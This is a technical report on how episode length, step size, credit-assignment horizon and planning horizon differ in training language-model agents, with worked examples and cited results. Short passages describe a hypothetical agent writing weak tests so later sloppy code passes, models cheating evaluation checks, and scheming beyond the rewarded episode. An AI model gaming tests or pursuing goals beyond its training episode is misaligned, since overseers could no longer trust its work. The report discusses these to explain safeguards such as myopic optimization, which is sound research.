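# Task length, step granularity, credit-assignment horizon and planning horizon in agent training

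## Background: episodes, steps, rewards and four meanings of horizon

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts and receives a number, called a reward, for how well things went. The training program then adjusts the machine so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into agents, systems that carry out jobs such as writing and testing software over many actions. People often call this training "long-horizon" or, at the other extreme, "myopic". Those words can refer to how long the agent works, what counts as a single action, how far back the training credits actions for a reward, or how far ahead the agent looks. These four quantities can differ by factors of thousands within a single training run.

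### How reinforcement learning trains an agent

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the course Spinning Up, introduces the standard vocabulary. An agent interacts with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, but the agent often receives only part of that description, called an observation. The agent then takes an action, the environment changes, and the cycle repeats. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. In modern systems it is a neural network that usually gives a probability to each possible action instead of naming a single one. An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one run from a starting state to an end.

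During an episode the agent collects numerical rewards, and their total is the return. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many methods weight the total with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Late rewards count in full at γ = 1, while only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0. The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage of an action is how much higher the expected return is after taking that action than the policy's average from the same state.

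The commonest way to improve a policy is the policy gradient. A lecture slide from Stanford (2026) puts the intuition as "do more of the good stuff, less of the bad stuff". In symbols:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

Here θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and J(θ) is the expected return. The symbol ∇ means the direction in which to change θ so that the quantity after it rises fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, and E is an average over many episodes. For each action, the training program computes the parameter change that would make that action more likely, then scales the change by the rewards that followed.

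OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation* derives this form from a cruder one, which weights every action by the return of the whole episode, including rewards that came before the action. An action cannot have caused those earlier rewards, and their contribution averages out to zero and adds only noise, so the training program can drop them. It can also subtract a baseline, usually the value function, which makes the estimate steadier without changing its average. The resulting weight is an estimate of the advantage. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns 0, and the agent succeeds half the time from some point. An action at that point then gets a weight of +0.5 in a successful attempt and −0.5 in a failed one. If the agent instead succeeded 95% of the time from that point, the weight in a successful attempt would be only +0.05.

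Much of the disagreement about horizons concerns Gₜ. The formula above sums every later reward in the episode, but a training method can discount distant rewards, cut them off, or replace them with a learned forecast.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how ordinary software turns such a model into an agent, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as an example. The software sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of available tools. The model either answers the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model writes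 a message to the user instead of requesting another tool call.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the accumulated text is its observation, and the files and programs on the computer are part of the environment. The action can be correctly described as either a complete command or a single token. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the complete command as the action, because the environment executes nothing until the command is finished, and assigns the reward to the command's last token. Each token can also be considered an action because the model generates the command one token at a time, choosing each with its own probability. *RAGEN* (2025) contrasts its many-turn formulation with earlier work in which training often meant one prompt, one response and one score, so the choice between these definitions hardly arose.

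"Turn" also has more than one meaning. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. In the training literature, a turn is usually one model output, up to the next response from the environment. This report uses the training meaning from here on.

### One coding agent, four quantities

Suppose a coding agent makes 120 tool calls in an episode, each lasting one minute and using 2,000 tokens, all counted as the model's own output. The episode takes 2 hours and 240,000 tokens, and the calls fall into 6 blocks of 20. A skilled person would need 8 hours for the same job. These figures are invented, but the proportions are ordinary. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000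 tokens a turn.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Episode length | How long one attempt by the agent runs | 2 hours, 120 turns or 240,000 tokens |
| Step | The unit that a training method treats as one action | A token, a turn, a block or the whole episode |
| Credit-assignment horizon ("credit horizon") | How much later a reward can come and still affect the reinforcement of an action | Anything up to 2 hours, depending on the training method |
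| Planning horizon | How far into the future the agent's own computation or written reasoning looks when it chooses an action | Unknown until someone studies the agent |

The log of the attempt shows the episode length. The 8 hours are the task length, which describes the job rather than this agent's attempt at it. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) criticize the field for using its basic terms very loosely. They define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete it. This definition is reasonable, but it still needs a unit. The coding agent made 120 decisions if each turn counts as one, or 6 if each block does.

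Whoever designs the training chooses what counts as a step. If each token is a step, the episode has 240,000 steps. If each block is a step, it has 6, each lasting 20 minutes and containing 40,000 tokens. If the whole episode is one step, no other step follows it.

The credit horizon depends on the training method too, and it can't be read from the log. Suppose the only reward comes from tests run on the finished code. If the developers use the full undiscounted return, that reward reinforces the first tool call, made two hours earlier. If another team ran the same agent on the same job but scored each call by itself, ignoring whatever came later, the credit horizon would be one minute. Even the stated objective does not always determine the credit horizon, since OpenAI notes that practitioners often aim at the undiscounted return while using discount factors in their value estimates.

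The training code has no setting that fixes the planning horizon. At its first call, the agent may plan all six blocks or consider only the next file. To find out how far ahead it plans, researchers have to read its written reasoning, examine its internal computation or run experiments on its behaviour.

### How the quantities come apart

A long episode does not require a long credit horizon. Suppose that each of the 120 calls tidies a different file, that an automatic checker scores each file immediately, and that no file depends on another. Each action then affects only its own reward, so the policy that does best minute by minute also does best over the two hours, and the developers can cut credit off after one minute without losing anything. But if tidying the third file renames a function that the ninetieth file uses, the resulting penalty comes 87 minutes later, and a one-minute credit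 horizon excludes it.

Immediate rewards do not by themselves shorten the credit horizon. With γ = 1 and the ordinary formula, the first call in this example still gets credit for all 120 scores, although it influenced only one of them and the other 119 are noise.

Language models show the opposite combination, a tiny step with behaviour that stays coherent over pages. Developers first train a model on existing text, scoring each prediction against the token that came next and never scoring the page as a whole. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the resulting models can still produce coherent paragraphs. A likely explanation is that the right next token often depends on what lies further ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of chess, where working out the opponent's replies several moves deep helps to predict a strong player's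 next move.

The same post notes that in a transformer, the standard design for language models, the computation at one token feeds into the predictions of later tokens, so training shapes that computation partly to improve those predictions. Ordinary training on existing text does not reward a prediction for making the rest of the text easier to predict, because the rest is already written. The post therefore splits "myopia" into three properties: not thinking about the future, not caring about later accuracy, and ignoring the effects of one's own output. It argues that the training goal of such models is myopic only in the last sense. The step in these models is one token, so a short step is poor evidence of a short planning horizon.

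### Why "myopic" needs a step

The word matters to people who oversee AI systems because they worry that an agent may take an early action in order to collect an undeserved reward later. Say the coding agent writes weak tests at call 5 and, at call 18, sloppy code that passes them. If training credits call 5 with the reward for passing, the agent will learn to write weak tests. Myopic optimization is meant to remove this incentive by reinforcing each step without counting the rewards that come after it. Farquhar and colleagues' training method, MONA, combines myopic optimization with an overseer's judgement of how useful each step will be later.

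How much protection the developers get depends on what counts as a step. If a step is one turn, call 5 receives no credit from anything at call 18. If a step is a block, both calls fall inside the first one, and a reward at the end of that block reinforces them together. Training would still give actions in the first block no credit for a scheme that succeeded in the fifth. If the step is the whole episode, there are no later rewards to exclude, so "myopic" training is the same as ordinary training on the final outcome, with a credit horizon of two hours.

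The last case is close to how researchers already describe a common form of training. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat training on human preferences as a one-step problem in which the whole response is the action. Zhang instead models a single response as a sequence of token-sized actions with a reward after the last. By his figures, a response to a hard competition math problem can run to about 23,000 tokens.

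The two descriptions give the same policy-gradient update if γ is 1 and both use the same baseline. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the same final score multiplies every term. The same training run can therefore be described as a one-step problem or a 23,000-step problem without any difference in what the model learns. Under the one-step description, the training is myopic by definition, even though the score at the end of the response reinforces its first token.

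## Task length and episode length

The coding agent's job takes 2 hours of wall-clock time, 120 turns and 240,000 tokens, and would take a skilled human 8 hours. These four lengths can't be converted into one another like miles and kilometres, because small changes to the agent, its computers or the person used for comparison can alter one without affecting the rest. The example and the changes below are hypothetical.

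| Change | Human working time | Clock time | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original attempt) | 8 hours | 2 hours | 120 | 240,000 |
| Faster computers halve the time of every call | 8 hours | 1 hour | 120 | 240,000 |
| One call starts a test run that takes an hour | 8 hours | 2 hours 59 minutes | 120 | 240,000 |
| The agent packs two commands into each call | 8 hours | 2 hours | 60 | 240,000 |
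| The agent reasons at twice the length, on computers twice as fast | 8 hours | 2 hours | 120 | 480,000 |
| The person already knows the code | 3 hours | 2 hours | 120 | 240,000 |

Differences of this size occur in practice. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks. In simulations of running time, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Both models were tested on the same tasks, so the time a person would need for them was the same.

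The time a human takes to complete a task does not depend on which agent attempts it, so it is useful for comparing agents. The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks uses this time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each model it tests. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, and Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives the statistics behind it.

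The method starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the version METR used for most of 2026. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with a program that checks the answer. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks while being timed, typically about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers finished the coding agent's job in 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean would be 8 hours, while the ordinary average would be 10. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's value instead.

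METR then gives the model tools and a control program, and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed the check by cheating and rescore them. The last step is to fit a curve relating success to task length:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The fitted parameters are α, which is higher for more capable models, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve falls in an S shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, which gives a shorter task length.

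For example, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes. Those two points imply a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by just over 40%. The same curve gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of completing the coding agent's 8-hour job.

A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average over tasks with very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Task length alone therefore predicts the average result much better than the result on a particular task.

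### From under an hour to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says the interval was this wide because the collection had few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and the newest models could already do nearly all the tasks.

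METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had estimated the same pace but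 expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Errors in the human times matter more for the new tasks than for the old ones, since most of the new tasks' times are estimates.

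Multiplying the human time a task takes by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that tasks barely got harder for AI models between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

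The working-week figure also doesn't apply to all kinds of work. In one of the new open-ended tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Faisal also reports a comparison by the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the horizon on real work at 80% reliability was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively.

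### What a time horizon does not measure

In METR's measure, an "eight-hour time horizon" refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up less. The coding agent, which needs 2 hours for an 8-hour job, is typical.

METR counts a long list of small, unrelated jobs as a short task repeated many times. For example, it treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, if the coding agent spent its 120 calls tidying 120 unrelated files, the 8 hours of human work would be a 4-minute task done 120 times. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

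That requirement makes the measure more relevant to credit assignment and planning, but the measure doesn't determine either horizon. METR tests finished models, so its results don't show how far back the developers' training method carried a reward. Two laboratories could train with credit horizons of one minute and two hours and produce models that score the same. An agent might also debug a system for hours without planning far ahead, if it kept a good record of what it had tried and used that record and the latest fault to choose the next repair.

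### Episode length, context and memory

An agent's ability to keep such a record is separate from the length of its episodes. Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's horizon, its number of steps, from two properties that people often confuse with it. Context length is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

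Suppose the coding agent's model has a context of 100,000 tokens. The episode produces 240,000, and tool results take up more room. The agent can still finish if its control program writes a summary after each 40,000-token block and starts the next block from that summary. The episode is still 240,000 tokens long, although the model's context never holds more than a fraction of it. A summary may leave out something that matters later, such as the function renamed in the third file.

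The credit horizon can be longer than the model's context. The training program has the full log, so it can reinforce the first call with a reward that arrives after the last one, even if the first call dropped out of the model's context an hour earlier. Conversely, a model that can take in a million tokens may have been trained entirely on single-turn episodes.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish an episode from a session, which is a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. If the user closes the laptop after the third block and resumes the next morning, the episode spans two sessions, and its clock time depends on whether the night is included. A session can also contain several episodes, as when the user assigns three small jobs in a row. "Long-term memory" can therefore mean memory that lasts beyond the episode or beyond the session.

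Chen and colleagues report that the same model also completes longer tasks when it runs inside a better control program. METR chooses a control program for each model before testing it, so its time horizons describe the model and control program together.

### Turn limits in training

Developers usually set a maximum number of turns for an episode, and an agent that reaches it without finishing gets no reward. If the limit were 100 turns, the coding agent would fail every attempt that needed 120, even if the work was going well. Training would then have no successful long attempts to reinforce. A very high limit can waste money, because developers pay for every turn even when the agent is making no progress.

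*Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a higher turn limit helps by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with fixed limits ranging from 10 to 80 turns. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. The tasks came from AppWorld, which simulates everyday applications such as email and shopping, and BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly over several turns.

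On AppWorld, the best-of-eight score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 turns to about 60% with a limit of 30, then stayed level up to a limit of 60. On BFCL, the score stayed level between limits of 20 and 50. The paper gives 50 turns as the longest attempt either benchmark allows, so the evidence for a plateau comes mainly from limits below 50.

The researchers then built a controller that adjusts the limit during training. It sets a target by taking the 90th percentile of the lengths of the last 100 successful attempts and adding 10 turns for exploration. After each model update, it moves the limit a tenth of the way towards that target. If the 90th percentile were 24 turns, the target would be 34, so a limit of 15 would rise to 16.9 and a limit of 50 would fall to 48.4. In tests that started at 10 and 50 turns, the limit settled within the level stretch both times.

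The table gives average success rates, in per cent, for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| Turn limit during training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5 | 56.6 | 66.9 | 68.8 |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1 | 65.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Raised in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 55.8 | 70.5 |
| Raised steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2 | 67.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
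| Elastic Horizon | 39.5 | 77.9 | 71.6 | 73.6 |

The controller did best in every column, and on AppWorld it used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step than training with a fixed limit. A fixed limit of 50 lies inside the level stretch on both benchmarks, yet the larger model scored 12 points lower with it on AppWorld than with the controller, so the limit's final value can't explain the gap. Perhaps a tighter limit early in training prevents many long, useless attempts, which would fit earlier findings that large initial limits lead to redundant reasoning and unproductive actions.

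The controller also needs successes to learn from. If the coding agent's training began with a limit of 15 turns and the job needed at least 100, no attempt would succeed and the limit would never change. Zhang, Meng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and they also note that using one limit for all tasks gives easy tasks too many turns and hard ones too few.

In these experiments, the reward comes at the end of the episode and reinforces every turn before it, so a higher turn limit allows both longer episodes and longer delays between an action and its reward. To find out which makes training harder, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

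### Varying the horizon without changing the task

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) did this earlier for credit assignment in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to label handwritten digits, with an immediate reward of 1 for each correct label. The digits came in a continuous stream with no episodes, and their order was random, so a label affected no later digit or reward.

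The researchers used "horizon length", h, to mean a setting of the discount factor, γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1). At h = 1, γ is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, the largest value they tried, γ is about 0.992 and each label also gets credit for hundreds of rewards it did not influence, as the first call does in the earlier case of the 120 unrelated files.

Hilton and colleagues worked out how much the noise should cost. The variance of the policy gradient is approximately

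Σ + Π (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the variance that the task itself produces and Π is the part due to misplaced credit. The bracket is 0 at h = 1, about 14 at h = 16 and about 254 at h = 256. Twice the variance requires twice as many samples to average it out, so the training needed should grow roughly in a straight line with h, above a fixed minimum. The number of digits the networks needed to reach 99% accuracy followed that line closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks.

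Later papers cite the result on the best network size for a given amount of training compute. The relation is N = k·Cᵃ, where N is the best size, C is the training compute, k is the coefficient and a is the exponent. If a longer horizon means that every size of network needs ten times the compute, k falls but a stays the same, so the line on a log-log graph moves sideways and keeps its slope. Hilton and colleagues found that the horizon "mostly" changed the coefficient. The slope became somewhat shallower at long horizons, but that measurement was unreliable because the larger networks had not trained for long enough.

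*Elastic Horizon* cites this finding in support of matching the turn limit to the agent's ability. That goes beyond what the finding shows, because Hilton and colleagues varied how far credit extended in a task where it never needed to extend beyond one step. They did not vary a turn limit or the length of a task. They were also cautious about other settings, noting that independent digits remove the need to explore. They speculated that in most environments the relevant horizon depends on how long rewards lag behind the actions the agent is currently learning, with γ setting only an upper bound.

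### Two senses of "episode"

The stream of digits had no episodes that an observer could point to, but training still rewarded good choices over a definite span. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the unit that people naturally mark off, such as a game, a conversation or a coding job, the *intuitive episode*. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time over which training pressures the model to optimize. Training discourages the model from giving up reward within that span for the sake of something after it.

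For the coding agent, the intuitive episode is the two-hour job. The incentivized episode is also two hours if every job starts from a fresh copy of the files and its final test score reinforces all 120 calls. Suppose instead that the agent does five jobs on the same files from Monday to Friday, and the developers reinforce all five with a single score on Friday evening. The logs would still contain five two-hour attempts, but the incentivized episode would be the week, because training would favour a Monday action that lowered Monday's test results and made Friday's work much easier. If the developers gave each action credit only for rewards within its own 20-minute block, the incentivized episode would be at most 20 minutes.

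Carlsmith draws the distinction to ask whether a model might come to care about what happens after the incentivized episode ends. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to have such goals, but the model could still have them, because the incentivized episode describes what training rewards, which need not match the model's own goals.

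## What counts as one step

The developers chose the 20-minute block in that last example. The choice of step determines which rewards count as coming after an action, and it can also determine how soon the agent can react to a surprise.

### Steps in control and robotics

Engineers who train robots also have to choose what counts as one step. A robot arm may accept new motor commands 50 times a second, while a useful movement takes several seconds.

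| Step | What the agent chooses | Can it react before the step ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive action | One command at the finest time scale | No |
| Repeated action | One command, held for a fixed time | No |
| Action chunk | A short sequence of commands | No |
| Option | A sub-policy with its own stopping rule | Yes |

The option is the most general of these. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it by the states in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent then follows, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door could start wherever there is a door, reach for the handle and turn it, and stop once the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always stops after one time step, and a fixed sequence of actions is an option too.

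In a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, every action takes one time step. An agent that chooses only among options, and runs each one to its end, faces a semi-Markov decision process, in which actions take varying amounts of time. The value of starting option o in state s is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ]

Here k is the number of time steps the option lasts, r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, and V(sₖ) is the expected return from the state in which the option stops. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups the first k terms into a single reward, so the equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary action, except that γ is raised to the power k. This makes slow options less valuable. Suppose two blocks of tool calls lead to the same state of the code, with no reward on the way, and γ is 0.99 per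 call. A 10-call block is then worth 90% of that state's value, and a 20-call block is worth 82%.

Large steps can make planning much faster. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four connected rooms, with options that walked from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways. With single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per pass, and most cells still had a value of zero after two passes. With the doorway options, every cell had an accurate value after two passes. But when the researchers moved the goal to the middle of a room, the planner could not solve the task with the doorway options alone, so they added the single moves back. In principle, an agent with all the primitive actions can always do at least as well as one with options, so large steps help only if they suit the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that bad subgoals or unstable stopping rules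 can make learning worse than using no options.

### Steps for language models

The table shows the coding agent's episode under four choices of step.

| Step | Steps in the episode | Tokens per step | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 240,000 | 1 | 0.03 seconds |
| Turn | 120 | 2,000 | 1 minute |
| Block | 6 | 40,000 | 20 minutes |
| Whole episode | 1 | 240,000 | 2 hours |

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the token as the default step, but also covers a few systems that replace tokens with learned, more compact actions, which a second model turns into text. Researchers have tested these systems only at moderate scale. Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEM* that treating each token as a step makes episodes thousands of steps long and requires a reward for every added token, which is hard to judge. Successful applications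 therefore tend to reward only the outcome and set the discount factor γ to 1.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, argue that turns work better than tokens as steps for agents, because token steps add uneven amounts of text. In the coding agent's turns, 1,999 of every 2,000 steps add a single token, while the last may add a token and a long test log. Li and colleagues say that a network that learns to estimate values from both kinds of step tends towards an average of the two and becomes less accurate.

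Under the plain policy gradient, as the background section showed, the same final score can produce the same update whether the step is a token or a whole response. With more elaborate methods, the choice of step changes the update. PPO, a common training method, removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one round of training. Suppose the limit is 20% and an update makes each of a turn's 2,000 tokens 0.1% more likely. No token is near the limit, but the token probabilities multiply, so the whole turn becomes 1.001²⁰⁰⁰, or about 7.4, times as likely. The limit therefore takes effect only if the step is a turn. Li and colleagues note that developers can instead measure the turn's change by the geometric mean of the token probability ratios, which is 1.001 here.

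Defining a step as one turn still leaves open which of the turn's tokens receive credit. *TRCA* (2026) computes one advantage for each complete command and applies it only to the command's tokens, not to the reasoning before it. If 1,900 of the 2,000 tokens in the coding agent's turn were reasoning, the advantage would apply to only the other 100.

The largest step is the whole episode. *SeeUPO* (2026) calls the one-step view of a single response a "contextual bandit". Liu and colleagues explain that many developers extend this view to agents by treating all the turns together as one action and excluding the tool results from the update. They then can't reward individual turns or use the discount factor γ to favour quick solutions, because discounting applies only between steps.

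Liu and colleagues tested discounting by turn in a game where a model guesses a hidden number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether the number is larger or smaller. The best strategy, halving the remaining range each time, takes about 5.6 guesses. Models trained with lower γ used fewer turns and approached that number.

### Fixed chunks and reactive blocks

A turn resembles an action chunk because no new information arrives from the environment while the model writes its 2,000 tokens, so the agent misses no chance to react if the turn is treated as one step. A block is an option because the coding agent receives 20 tool results during its block and can use each one when it writes the next call.

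Suppose the agent instead put all 20 commands into a script and ran it without reading any output. That would be a chunk fixed in advance. Now say that at five points in the block the tests reveal one of two equally likely faults, and each fault needs a different repair. An agent that reads the results can choose the right repair every time. The fixed script has to name one repair at each point, and it gets all five right only one time in 32. (A script that checks for each fault and branches accordingly is no longer a fixed chunk, because its later commands depend on earlier results.)

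The reactive block gives the agent more power than a fixed chunk of the same length. The agent can do everything the chunk allows, since it can ignore the results, and much that the chunk rules out. It can also adjust a plan within a single step, which matters when developers rely on step boundaries to limit what training rewards.

### Q-chunking

Fixed chunks have an advantage when an agent learns from old data. Many robotics methods estimate the value of each action from stored attempts, some of them by people or by earlier versions of the policy. The standard update moves the estimate for an action towards its immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next action. Using an estimate in place of the later rewards is called bootstrapping. Its drawback here is that a reward at the end of an attempt affects earlier estimates only one step further back with each update. A faster update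 adds up h actual rewards before it turns to an estimate:

Q(s₀, a₀) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰQ(sₕ, aₕ)

The left side is the value of one action, but the rewards on the right depend on h actions. If an older, worse policy chose the later ones, the estimate for the first action comes out too low. Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, remove this bias by making the whole chunk the action:

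Q(s₀, a₀ … aₕ₋₁) ← r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰQ(sₕ, aₕ … a₂ₕ₋₁)

The method is called Q-chunking. Suppose a stored attempt by the coding agent opens the right file at call 1 and makes a useless edit in calls 2 to 5. The first formula lowers the estimate for opening the file, even though the current policy would follow it with a better edit. Q-chunking treats the five calls as one action, so the low score applies to the whole sequence, including the useless edit. Each update still carries value estimates back five calls.

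Li, Zhou and Levine tested the method on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks with rare rewards. Each system trained for a million steps on stored data, then for another million while practicing the tasks. Q-chunking, with chunks of five actions, averaged 86% success. Its closest one-step counterpart averaged 63%, and that counterpart with the biased multi-step update averaged 50%. On the tasks with four cubes, the hardest group, the three averages were 73%, 12% and 0%.

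Better value estimates may explain only part of this gain, because chunking also changed how the robot explored. Early in training, its arm paused less often and reached a wider range of positions. Chunking didn't help every method. Q-chunking keeps the robot's chunks close to those in the stored data. When the researchers added chunks to an older method without that constraint, its average fell from 67% to 61%.

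Li, Zhou and Levine also varied the chunk length on tasks with three cubes. Performance improved as chunks grew to 10 actions. With chunks of 25, the robot learned faster at first but ended with lower performance, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. They suspect that very long chunks either leave the robot too slow to react or are too hard for the network to predict.

### Valuing one unit and executing another

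The chunked update is unbiased only if the agent that collected the data did not choose its actions in response to what happened during the chunk. For example, suppose a coding agent always runs the tests, reads the result and applies the matching repair. In its data, the sequence "run the tests, apply repair A" always succeeds, because the agent used it only when the fault was A. If the fault is A half the time, another agent that commits to this sequence in advance will succeed only half the time.

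Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, measured how much damage this can do. Let ε be the largest difference in probability between what happens in the data and what happens when an agent replays the same actions without looking. For a policy that replays the data's chunks, the error in the estimated value is at most

γε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γʰ) ]

If ε is 0, there is no error. With γ = 0.99, chunks of five actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per action, values range from 0 to 100. An ε of 1% can then shift an estimate by up to about 17.

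Their remedy is to value a long chunk and execute only its beginning. One network estimates the value of, say, 25 actions. A second network scores the first one or five of those actions by the highest value that the full chunk could reach if the rest were chosen well:

Qᴾ(s, first part) ≈ max over the remaining actions of Q(s, whole chunk)

The robot carries out the first part, observes the result and chooses again. The table shows the average scores of this method and its alternatives over six groups of difficult simulated tasks, including puzzles and a maze for a humanoid robot.

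| Method | Unit valued | Unit executed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step update | One action | One action | 14 |
| Q-chunking | A chunk | The same chunk | 25 |
| Q-chunking, stopped early | A long chunk | Its beginning | 36 |
| Multi-step update | One action | One action | 68 |
| Decoupled Q-chunking | A long chunk | Its beginning | 82.5 |

The two methods that stop early differ in what the policy has to predict. In the weaker one, the policy still has to predict a complete long chunk, most of which the robot discards. The biased multi-step update beat decoupled Q-chunking on two of the six groups, 95 to 92 and 91 to 83. That fits the theory of Li, Park and Levine, which guarantees an advantage for chunks only when the stored behaviour is poor enough that the multi-step bias outweighs the error from replaying actions without responding to new observations.

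Sutton and colleagues had already separated the two units in 1999. Their agent first estimates the value of running each option to its end. While following an option, it compares the value of continuing with that of switching, and switches whenever that looks better. They proved that, with correct values, this never lowers the expected return. In one navigation task, an agent that went all the way to each landmark needed 600 steps to reach the goal. An agent that could switch early cut the corners and needed 474, while the best possible route took 425. Similarly, a developer could estimate the value of completing each of the coding agent's 20-call blocks and still let the agent abandon a block after its third call.

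### When steps become very small

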